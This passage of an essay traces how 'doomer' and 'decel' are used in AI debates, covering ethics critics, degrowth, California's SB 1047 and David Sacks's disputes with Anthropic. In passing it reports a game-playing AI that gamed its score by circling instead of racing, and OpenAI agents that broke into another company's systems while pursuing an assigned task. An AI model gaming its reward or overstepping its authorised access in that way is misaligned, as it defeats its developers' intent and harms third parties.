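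The interviews show why they might want another word, since none of them sounds despairing or gives a date for the end of the world. The subheading for Hinton describes him as a Nobel laureate "who's not sure what's coming". Russell said that the case for worry "isn't about imminence", although critics often mock doomers for predicting that superhuman machines will arrive soon. Most of those interviewed thought that dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had thought a year before, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Toner argued that even if artificial general intelligence took another 30 years, many people should be working on it now.

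Sceptics also used "doomer" in headlines, usually in quotation marks. *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, a column in *China Daily* (Edesess, 2026), presented the worry as a product of extraordinary hype. Quotation marks distance a writer from a word, so it is a little strange that the sympathetic headlines in *The Atlantic* and *MIT Technology Review* left them out. Perhaps their editors thought the word had become ordinary, or wanted something shorter than "AI safety advocates".

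In April 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer handled the name more carefully in a report on the movement's work with online video makers. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* has "doomer" in its web address but not in its headline. The text attributes the word to the movement's opponents, including political fundraising groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump, and says that people sometimes call the cause "AI safety".

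The report described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced video makers, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean human extinction or automation at work. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs. Outside the fellowship, the British campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of a science show by the YouTube presenter Hank Green that 1.8 million people watched. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so calling him a "doomer influencer" because of the sponsorship would misrepresent his beliefs.

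## Safety researchers, AI ethics critics and degrowth advocates under one label

In a 2024 version of Wikipedia's article on effective accelerationism, the explanation of "decels" linked the word "deceleration" to the article on degrowth, the position that rich economies should reduce production and consumption. Whoever added the link treated people who worry about AI and people who want a smaller economy as one group. Andreessen's list of enemies had encouraged this grouping, and in December 2023 Santiago Cortés had given "de-growthers" as a synonym for "decels".

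AI ethics critics also called safety researchers "doomers," but they complained that these researchers believed too much in the industry's promises and expected technology to deliver paradise. Other opponents accused the same researchers of hating technology.

### "Decel" as another word for degrowth

Degrowth advocates object to economic growth in general, whereas safety researchers object to one product, usually only until somebody can make it safe. Vansintjan (2017), in *Accelerationism… and degrowth?*, described degrowth as shrinking production and consumption to make society more equitable. He wrote that its supporters spend much of their time correcting misunderstandings, such as the belief that they oppose trees growing or would give up healthcare.

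Safety researchers and degrowth advocates would object to different AI projects. If a company built a very capable AI system that everyone agreed was safe, and the economy began to grow by 20 per cent a year, a safety researcher would be delighted. A degrowth advocate would ask how much energy and material the growth used, and would probably want to stop it. If a small laboratory instead trained a deceptive system on very little electricity, the safety researcher would want to stop the project, but degrowth theory would give no reason to object.

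AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* starts from a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander that AI safety researchers mix socially with the researchers who make AI more powerful, while environmentalists and oil companies mostly keep apart. The post attributes this to a shared goal: both kinds of AI researcher want humanity to reach a technological utopia and think AGI is the best tool for building it. If that is right, safety researchers are closer to the accelerationists than to anyone who wants the economy to shrink. One reader complained that the post misrepresented degrowth, saying that degrowth researchers know very well why they want less economic activity, but did not dispute its description of AI safety.

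Effective altruists don't seem to have much sympathy for degrowth either. *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a post on the movement's forum, complains that they dismiss it without engaging with the arguments. The writer thinks pausing AI and degrowth both face the objection that they are impossible, and adds that ecological collapse might itself count as an existential risk. The parallel is fair for the practical obstacles, since a country that pauses AI or shrinks its economy alone gives up money and power while its rivals carry on. But the writer also expected the comparison to be "very unpopular" on the forum, which suggests that effective altruists there didn't generally support degrowth.

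### Luddites and the Unabomber

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compared people who worry about AI with enemies of technology years before anyone called them decels. Its annual Luddite Award was named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In December 2015 it published a list of ten nominees that included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" alongside campaigners against genetically modified food (ITIF, 2015). After a month of public voting, ITIF gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned about AI, naming Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking (ITIF, 2016). The coalition won with 27 per cent of the vote, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

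Musk was an odd person for ITIF to call a Luddite. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, an article in Ubiquity attacking the awards, noted that a year earlier the main one had gone to the American states that stopped Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers. ITIF had thus gone from defending Musk's company to denouncing him. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, partly admitted the problem. He asked whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites, answered "No, of course not", and called them pioneers of science and technology. He objected that their warnings spread panic, which might discourage investment in AI.

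Under Atkinson's standard, anyone whose words might slow a technology down is a Luddite, whatever that person thinks of technology. The standard is consistent, and it explains how TechCrunch could later use Musk as its example of a decel. But an engineer who reports a fault in an aircraft would also count as a Luddite. Ubiquity replied with the headline "Not all innovation is good".

The comparison with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is much nastier. Kaczynski was a mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs because he wanted industrial society to collapse. After he died in June 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over new technology, published *The Unabomber Was an AI Doomer Obviously*. Kaczynski's manifesto does discuss intelligent machines, but his view of AI followed from his wish to get rid of most modern technology.

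A reader of Pessimists Archive objected that "the ravings of the deranged" are no evidence about AI in either direction. The reader agreed with the newsletter that stopping all technological progress is almost never the answer, but made an exception for unusually dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons. The reader argued that the world could pause AI until safety research catches up and still have fusion reactors and printed organs. Many AI safety advocates hold a similar view, which Kaczynski would have hated.

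The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* made the connection with violence again in 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home and, two days later, someone reportedly fired a gun at it. Nobody was hurt. The article blamed a coalition of intellectuals close to effective altruism, which it called "AI Doomers", for the ideas behind the attacks, though it distinguished them from people who merely find AI annoying. Its question about "what kind of ideas" led to the violence concerns whether their argument about extinction could inspire an attack, not whether that argument is correct.

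Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, better fits the accelerationists' picture. In 2000 he argued in *Wired* for broad moratoria on whole fields of new technology. According to Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, the thinkers who later founded AI safety, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, found Joy's proposal unacceptable because it would deprive humanity of a magnificent future. They looked instead for a way to build the dangerous machines safely. Torres is a severe critic of the field and has no reason to flatter it, so this account is useful evidence against the charge that AI safety grew out of hostility to technology.

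### "Doomer" as the ethics critics use it

Matteo Wong's "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" appeared in *The Atlantic* in June 2023, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Wong argued that the companies' warnings about a future apocalypse distracted people from the harm their products were already doing. In this sense, a doomer could be a chief executive racing to build the technology he warned about.

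After the OpenAI crisis, the technology writer Molly White developed the argument in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed. She used "AI doomers" for safety advocates close to effective altruism, a movement she thought had much in common with effective accelerationism because both assumed that super-powerful AI was imminent. She argued that people who believe AI may soon turn everyone into paperclips, or cure every disease, will pay less attention to underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights. White called this "incredibly convenient" for those who stand to profit from AI. She also noted that effective altruists often want AI to arrive more slowly but still want it to arrive, a distinction that is lost when they are called "decels".

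The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna express the same view in their book *The AI Con*. On KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, they described AI boosters and doomers as flip sides of the same coin. According to the podcast Voices of VR, they think so because both sides assume AI is all-powerful and inevitable. A review in the design magazine Eye adds that Bender and Hanna think doomers exaggerate the industry's importance while ignoring the damage it does to people and the planet. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, either now or in the near future. If she is right, predictions that AI will kill or save everyone are both flawed, because it is unclear what "AI" refers to.

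Another critic, Meredith Whittaker, runs the messaging service Signal. In an interview that Belshaw summarises in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she contrasted the people AI systems already harm, who are often marginalised, with the very powerful people whom the doomers' scenarios threaten. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* blamed newspapers for the panic and listed the *New York Times* alongside tabloids with headlines about psycho chatbots.

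These critics are right that predictions of doom can help sell AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, point out that messages lose their details as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can turn into "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman meant it, the best-known campaigner against building superhuman AI helped create one of the companies most determined to build it. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure how much such messages affect AI development, and one founder's remark is not enough to establish it.

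Newport also thinks AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe, and he complains of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He argues that a company that believes its products may cause terrible harm should not carry on as it does, and that one that doesn't believe this is "laundering the anxiety of millions" for its shareholders. He wants AI companies to behave like makers of ordinary consumer products, who explain what their tools are good for and do not plan to endanger humanity. This is a strong complaint against the companies, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who sells no AI and wants the companies to stop.

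Safety advocates can reply that a premise both sides accept may still be true. People who want a nuclear power station and people who fear an accident there both assume that the reactor would work, and nobody would conclude that the danger is hype. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects other replies. Safety researchers complain that ethics critics call their fears a fetish, a religion or "wishful worries" instead of saying where the argument goes wrong. They point out that nobody has a method for ensuring that a very capable system's goals are compatible with people's. If such a system is coming, they say, dealing only with today's algorithmic harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

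That last reply would justify a good deal of neglect, and someone who has spent ten years on discriminatory hiring software could understandably find it insulting. It also assumes what the critics deny. The dispute is therefore mostly about how capable AI systems will become, and on that question the critics' position has weakened since 2023. Some of them called language models "spicy autocorrect", which is hard to reconcile with the 700 OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026. Wong's own view had shifted by August 2025, when he wrote that there was "simply more, and more concerning, evidence to discuss" and mentioned the arrival of "reasoning" models and agents. None of this shows that AI could kill everyone, but it does make it less plausible that the safety advocates are worrying about a product that doesn't exist.

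Torres's objection does not depend on AI being hype. With Timnit Gebru, Torres popularised the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Torres's account, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital "posthumans", so never building the technology would count as an existential catastrophe. An "aligned" superintelligence would be one that delivers this utopia. Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist" because ordinary human beings might have no place in it.

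Torres is right about the hopes of some founders. Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", which accelerationists who call him a decel might not expect. But Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk also covered the destruction of intelligent life on Earth, and a researcher can work on preventing that without wanting anyone to live inside a computer. Many people who use the word "alignment" mean only that a system should do what its users and makers intend. The charge is fair to a group of writers, but much less so to the field, which now employs people who may never have read them.

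### Four people and four questions

The differences are easier to see person by person. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out his hopes for AI in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Gebru has not drawn up a comparable list of predictions, but she has made her attitude clear. She stood in for Bender as a host of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that ridicules claims about AI. In her endorsement of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, printed with a sample of the book, she says that none of us need to accept AI "being shoved down our throats". Degrowth does not come with a view on AI, so for the degrowth economist the table uses descriptions of the position by writers on degrowth.

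| | Will AI soon be very powerful? | Could it cause extinction? | Should it slow down? | Is other technology welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eliezer Yudkowsky** | Yes, and suddenly. Aaronson describes him as expecting AI to turn from harmless-looking to murderous within hours or days. | Yes. Wong cites the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. | Yes. Anthis and colleagues call him one of the most vocal supporters of slowing it. | Yes. Torres quotes his "glorious transhumanist future". |
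| **Dario Amodei** | Yes. *Machines of Loving Grace* says it could come as early as 2026. | Possibly. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts estimates of catastrophe by him and other company heads at about 10 to 25 per cent. | In 2025 *The Economics of p(doom)* had him on a path of "unabated AI development". The industry's own calls for a slower pace came in 2026. | Yes. *Machines of Loving Grace* hopes for decades of medical progress in a few years. |
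| **Timnit Gebru** | No. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 she joined in popping "AI hype". | She thinks the talk misguided. Citation Needed contrasts her with "AI doomers" as someone who keeps to the plausible. | She would rather people refused it, judging by her endorsement of Bender and Hanna. | Yes. Citation Needed credits her with years of work for responsible machine learning. |
| **A degrowth economist** | The position needs no answer. Vansintjan defines it by production and consumption. | The catastrophe to fear is ecological collapse, according to *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*. | Where it adds to production and consumption, which Vansintjan says must shrink. | Some of it. Vansintjan has supporters insist that they like healthcare. |

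Only Yudkowsky clearly fits Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a decel. Gebru doubts the rapid progress mentioned in the definition, and the degrowth economist would want to shrink the car industry just as much. Whether Amodei fits depends on the year. All four might support a law that made data centres harder to build, though for different reasons, so an investor in data centres might see little reason to distinguish between them.

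The ethics critics use "doomer" for somebody who expects very powerful AI and fears it. This definition is neater, and it includes Yudkowsky and Amodei but not the other two. But the critics connect doomers with boosters through a shared forecast that AI will become very powerful, and Yudkowsky and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from that forecast about whether to run an AI company. Predicting how the two men would behave requires asking the other questions as well.

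The evidence in Gebru's row is thinner than in the others because it consists of an endorsement and a podcast remark rather than a worked-out position. The last row describes what follows from degrowth as its advocates define it, but an individual economist who holds that view could also be terrified of AI or use it every day.

### Whether opinions form two camps

People with varied opinions can still form two groups if those opinions tend to go together. Three studies have examined this in different ways, with differing results.

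Field's survey comes closest to finding distinct camps. He drew nine statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections to AI safety, and asked 111 experts to rate them. He had contacted 1,090 people, and most of the safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship he had taken part in. The two outlooks he identifies are sets of answers that tended to go together. For example, people who thought AI systems will remain tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated.

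These are clusters of beliefs, however, and people can hold some beliefs from each. Field connected two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other (0.25 × 0.25), so many people could agree with one statement and reject the other. Only 17 per cent of the experts agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Contrary to what might be expected, people in industry rejected that statement slightly more firmly than the safety researchers did, with average ratings of 1.86 and 2.14 out of 5, though both groups were small.

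Field's figures give the ethics critics some support, since safety researchers do seem to believe in the technology more than other experts do. They were the most inclined to think that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, with an average rating of 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry. Field did not ask about nuclear power or gene editing, so his survey cannot show directly whether safety researchers like technology in general. But most of them want AGI eventually, which people who dislike technology probably would not.

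Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about overseeing it, which would produce the same gap. Field also gave each participant a short text at random, either one of three warnings about technology (including Joy's) or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. Five minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support his suspicion.

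In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasons speakers gave for them, from long interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral, whereas a third of those about AI's effect on human relationships were neutral.

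The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on relationships. An optimist about jobs may say that AI will make the economy richer, and a pessimist may say that it will put drivers out of work, and both can be right. A middle position between "people can keep control of superintelligence" and "nobody can" is harder to find.

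This is the best evidence that "doomer" and its opposite mark a real division, at least on extinction. But the sample favours that result, because podcast hosts tend to invite people with firm views, and guests who are uncertain may never reach a conclusion that the software can count. The study also counts conclusions rather than people, so the published totals do not show whether those who are gloomy about extinction are also gloomy about jobs and friendship, as members of a single anti-technology camp would be.

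On existential risk, the speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the expert debate, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people will get a second chance after a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they always have, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Someone could hold either position without loving or hating technology or wanting power, so an insult aimed at motives misses most of what the two men are arguing about.

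Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found a debate over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. In the tweets, the words closest to a topic that the researchers labelled "existential risk" included "destroy" and "wipe out", but also "utopia". This fits Bender and Hanna's view, although words can appear in similar contexts without being used by the same people.

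The interviewees' views are more varied than the two-sided debate suggests. Deepak, a data scientist, compared AI companies to the British merchants who bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back to India. He was worried about power, not extinction. Erik blocked his company's project to automate a university's scholarship decisions because he thought it was a very bad idea, but he did not call for AI as a whole to slow down. Another interviewee said that he stops paying attention as soon as he hears a word like "catastrophic". An accelerationist could call Deepak and Erik decels, though neither would see himself as someone who fears superintelligence.

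Bristow and colleagues, whose paper's title includes "they're plural", argue that this variety is normal and that talk of two sides, mainly AI ethics and AI safety, does damage. They say both groups want rules for AI companies, distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same policies. Other people fit neither group's stereotype, including accelerationists, open-source developers, security experts, libertarians and people outside the rich countries. People may also take either side on many separate questions, such as whether AI companies have too much power and whether publishing powerful models is dangerous. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) had already described several factions, some worried about the distant future, some about deepfakes, and others focused on revenue or national security. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, a LessWrong post about an article for the American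 socialist magazine, separates people who fear extinction, people who think the idea of extinction does more harm than good and people who expect AI to be wonderful.

Bristow and colleagues argue that when every opinion on AI is assigned to one side or the other, people lose the allies who could vouch for them to their opponents. They cite climate change and Covid as warnings. The dispute had become so bitter that they withheld some of their references to protect the individuals concerned. They also admit that some ethics critics reject the idea of bridging the gap, though they believe these critics are a minority.

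Their case against two camps is strongest on what people value and which harms they work on, and weaker on extinction. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that one of the root differences between AI ethics and AI safety is how likely each thinks an out-of-control AI is, and that this disagreement feeds later ones about urgency, money and regulation. Koçak and colleagues found few neutral conclusions on the same question. So if someone has a high P(doom), others can reasonably guess several of her other opinions. "Doomer" is a crude name for this real pattern.

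Votes also divide people into two groups. A legislator can only vote for or against a licensing bill, so it makes sense to count the safety researcher, the ethics critic and the degrowth economist together if all three support it. The next bill would need a new count. Gebru might support a requirement to check hiring software for discrimination while Yudkowsky is indifferent, and probably neither would support a tax on growth.

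## "Doomer" in American AI policy fights, 2024–2025

In 2024, opponents of a bill in California's legislature used "doomer" and "decel" against the people behind it. By the summer of 2025, one of President Trump's advisers was attacking "Doomer narratives". He had far more influence over policy than the writers who had used "doomer" in California.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described a version that added yearly audits and a certificate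 of compliance, signed by developers under penalty of perjury. Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill and, according to Wiener, only if a developer had neglected its tests or precautions and a catastrophe followed. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, no existing model was expensive enough for the bill to cover as of 23 August.

Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, used both insults. After the state Senate passed the bill in May 2024, he wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that it would "cede control to a regulatory agency of unelected decels". The agency did not exist yet, so he seems to have assumed that anyone willing to enforce the law would want to slow AI down. He also called the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, a "doomersayer" non-profit and an "extremist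 organization".

In August, after Wiener had amended the bill, Chau blamed it on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the Center's salaries. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, he claimed that doomers were using "dirty tricks" because they thought they had little time left, either because they expected doomsday or because the public was turning against them. The same month, he wrote *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* for the libertarian magazine Reason.

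Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators who wanted advice got it from them. By "doomers" he meant people drawn mostly from effective altruism and funded mostly by it. He thought Congress had calmed down after the Senate consulted more than 150 people with different views, while Wiener had relied on the Center for AI Safety, part of what Ball called a "doomer echo chamber". Ball also noted that the Center's head, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if SB 1047 passed. Hendrycks later said he would give up his stake.

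That conflict of interest was fair to raise, but Ball's strongest objection to the bill applied regardless of who wrote it. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't control what strangers do with it, so a company that might be liable for their crimes may decide not to publish. Chau's worry that the bill would gradually reach small companies was weaker. He pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so more developers would pass the bill's threshold for computing power every year. But by July the bill also had the $100 million minimum, which few start-ups could reach.

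Ball wrote that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed SB 1047. Its opponents included the prominent AI researchers LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, as well as Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from labour organisations and "a host of tech companies", and listed Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice as co-sponsors alongside the Center's lobbying arm.

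People who believed AI was dangerous did not all support the bill. The Economist had counted Dario Amodei among the doomers in 2023, but in June 2024 he called the bill's rules premature, and Anthropic stepped back from supporting it. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, liked the aim of making developers more accountable but thought the bill misunderstood how people build AI. Some of the models it covered might come from public bodies or groups of researchers.

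### How the bill's supporters answered

Wiener told the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), "I'm not a doomer in any respect," and talked about AI's potential to cure cancer. Asked about the technology industry's main complaints, he said he had refused to require licences and had rejected strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. He added that people could already sue a careless developer under ordinary negligence law, and that this law was much broader than his bill.

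He also thought his critics contradicted themselves, because some called catastrophe science fiction and then said they couldn't possibly be liable if one happened. This is a good answer on liability, since if catastrophes are science fiction, a developer has little to fear from a law that lets the state sue only after one. But it doesn't address the audits and paperwork, which cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

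Nathan Calvin of the Center's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an "AI-terminator" would wake up and kill everyone. They might worry instead that foreign states would use AI to shut down power stations or design biological weapons. Aaronson made a similar point in *In Support of SB 1047*, writing that supporters didn't need to be "a Yudkowskyan doomer" who worries mainly about sudden leaps in AI's abilities. These answers were sensible if the aim was to pass a bill, but they did not challenge the insult itself, since Wiener and Aaronson said only that it described someone else.

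The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 in its final vote, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Ball approved of the veto, but he warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that anyone who relied on X would wrongly conclude that Newsom had given up on regulating AI. Newsom said he had signed 17 other AI bills from that session and intended to go further.

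### Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

David Sacks, one of the investors who had criticised OpenAI's board in 2023, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency by 2025. On 9 August he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and it disappointed many people. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would start to think AI was slowing down and feel less urgency about preparing for it.

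According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He argued that the leading models instead performed about equally well, that their makers kept overtaking one another, and that the models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that five large American companies were competing, so no single one held all the power, and that open-source models gave customers 80 to 90 per cent of the ability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. He also thought "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" were overhyped, because people still had to give models their goals, write detailed prompts and check the results.

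After GPT-5 came out, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, similarly called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction and said it had in effect turned out to be wrong. His claim was narrower than Sacks's and does not address most of safety advocates' concerns. Helen Toner, for instance, wanted people to start preparing however far off AGI was.

Sacks was right that the companies were close together. More than a year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still overtaking one another, which counts against anyone who expected one laboratory to be far ahead by now. It is weaker evidence about the take-off, because that forecast concerns what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, and even a firm believer would expect ordinary competition before then. Many people labelled doomers don't expect a sudden leap at all. In 2022, Aaronson's "Reform"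 group had already predicted a slow disaster.

AI has also taken on more of the work of improving AI since Sacks wrote. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI systems were contributing "non-trivial chunks of code" to the tools that would train their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, an estimate Anthropic made using its own models. No runaway improvement has followed, but an argument that depends on people doing the essential work gets weaker as they do less of it.

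Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems while pursuing a task that people had given them. Sacks could say that his claim remains true, since the agents did not set that task themselves. But they chose a means nobody had intended, and the loss-of-control argument starts from that kind of behavior.

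Sacks's point about competition addresses a different danger. He thought the most likely bad outcome was companies and the state joining forces to censor people with AI, and having five strong companies does make that harder. But if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, five companies building one are no less likely to cause an accident than one company, and competition may tempt them to hurry.

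Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His post therefore supports only the conclusion that one version of the forecast had not come true by August 2025. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the whole post approvingly. It was favorable toward GPT-5 but found nothing in the model to support the more extreme predictions of destruction or utopia.

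### Sacks and Jack Clark

On 13 October 2025, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding only a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he thought, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature", and he wrote that he was "deeply afraid".

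One of Clark's reasons was the behavior of an AI system that OpenAI had trained to get a high score in a boat-racing video game. He and Amodei described it in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The system never finished the race, and instead drove the boat in circles to hit the same high-score target repeatedly, setting the boat on fire each time. Clark argued that a chatbot trained to be helpful has the same problem, because its makers can reward only an approximation of what they want. He also worried that newer models sometimes seemed aware that they were tools.

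He still called himself an optimist about how far AI would go and about people's ability to make it work for them. He wanted AI companies to listen to people outside the industry, and he urged the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that misbehave. He did not ask for a pause or licences.

Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". This was Andreessen's "bootleggers" argument of 2023, now made by a presidential adviser against one company. The sentences that reporters quoted do not contain "doomer", and the accusation differs from the one Sacks had made in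 August, when he said that doomers were mistaken. He was now saying that Anthropic frightened people for its own benefit.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) gave a longer reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He cited Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department of War and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and defended its support for SB 53, a later California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols.

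SB 53 is the best test of the capture charge. It exempts any company with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. Anthropic may still have benefited if its large competitors faced duties that it found easy to meet. But Sacks's complaint was about start-ups, and SB 53 is poor evidence for it.

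It is also hard to see how Anthropic could be "principally responsible" for the states' interest in AI, as Sacks claimed. Wiener traced SB 1047 to dinners he held with people in the industry in early 2023, and Anthropic had been lukewarm about the bill. In 2025 Anthropic did oppose a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Sacks had a better point about the burden of many different state laws. Amodei agreed that a single national standard would be preferable, and said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow.

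The boat example is some evidence that Clark's fear was sincere, since he was writing about the problem years before Anthropic existed. His use of "creature" is easier to criticise, because it makes a product sound alive and impressive, which can help the company that sells it. Clark said in his preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware, so he could have made it without the word.

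### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation or a halt to AI development. She traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, among them Sam Bankman-Fried and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest source. Sacks called this "propaganda money". As evidence that it had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

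The poll can't show that, because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Sacks would need to show that Americans who had encountered the donors' message trusted AI less because of it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about the risks of cheating, bias and losing their jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the campaign had shaped public opinion as much as Sacks believed, extinction would probably rank higher among people's worries.

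Open Philanthropy replied that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but also posed unprecedented risks. In August, "Doomer" had meant someone with a particular forecast about self-improving AI. Three months later Sacks was applying it to a funding network that included university laboratories and bloggers. Open Philanthropy, the network's largest donor, paid for alignment research at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

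Chau had already made this accusation in his attack on SB 1047, naming Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the non-profit they helped to fund. It was more worrying to its targets when it came from Sacks, because he advised the president on which AI rules to support, whereas Chau could only urge Californians to reject a bill. In October, several AI safety groups told TechCrunch that allegations by Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, were an attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

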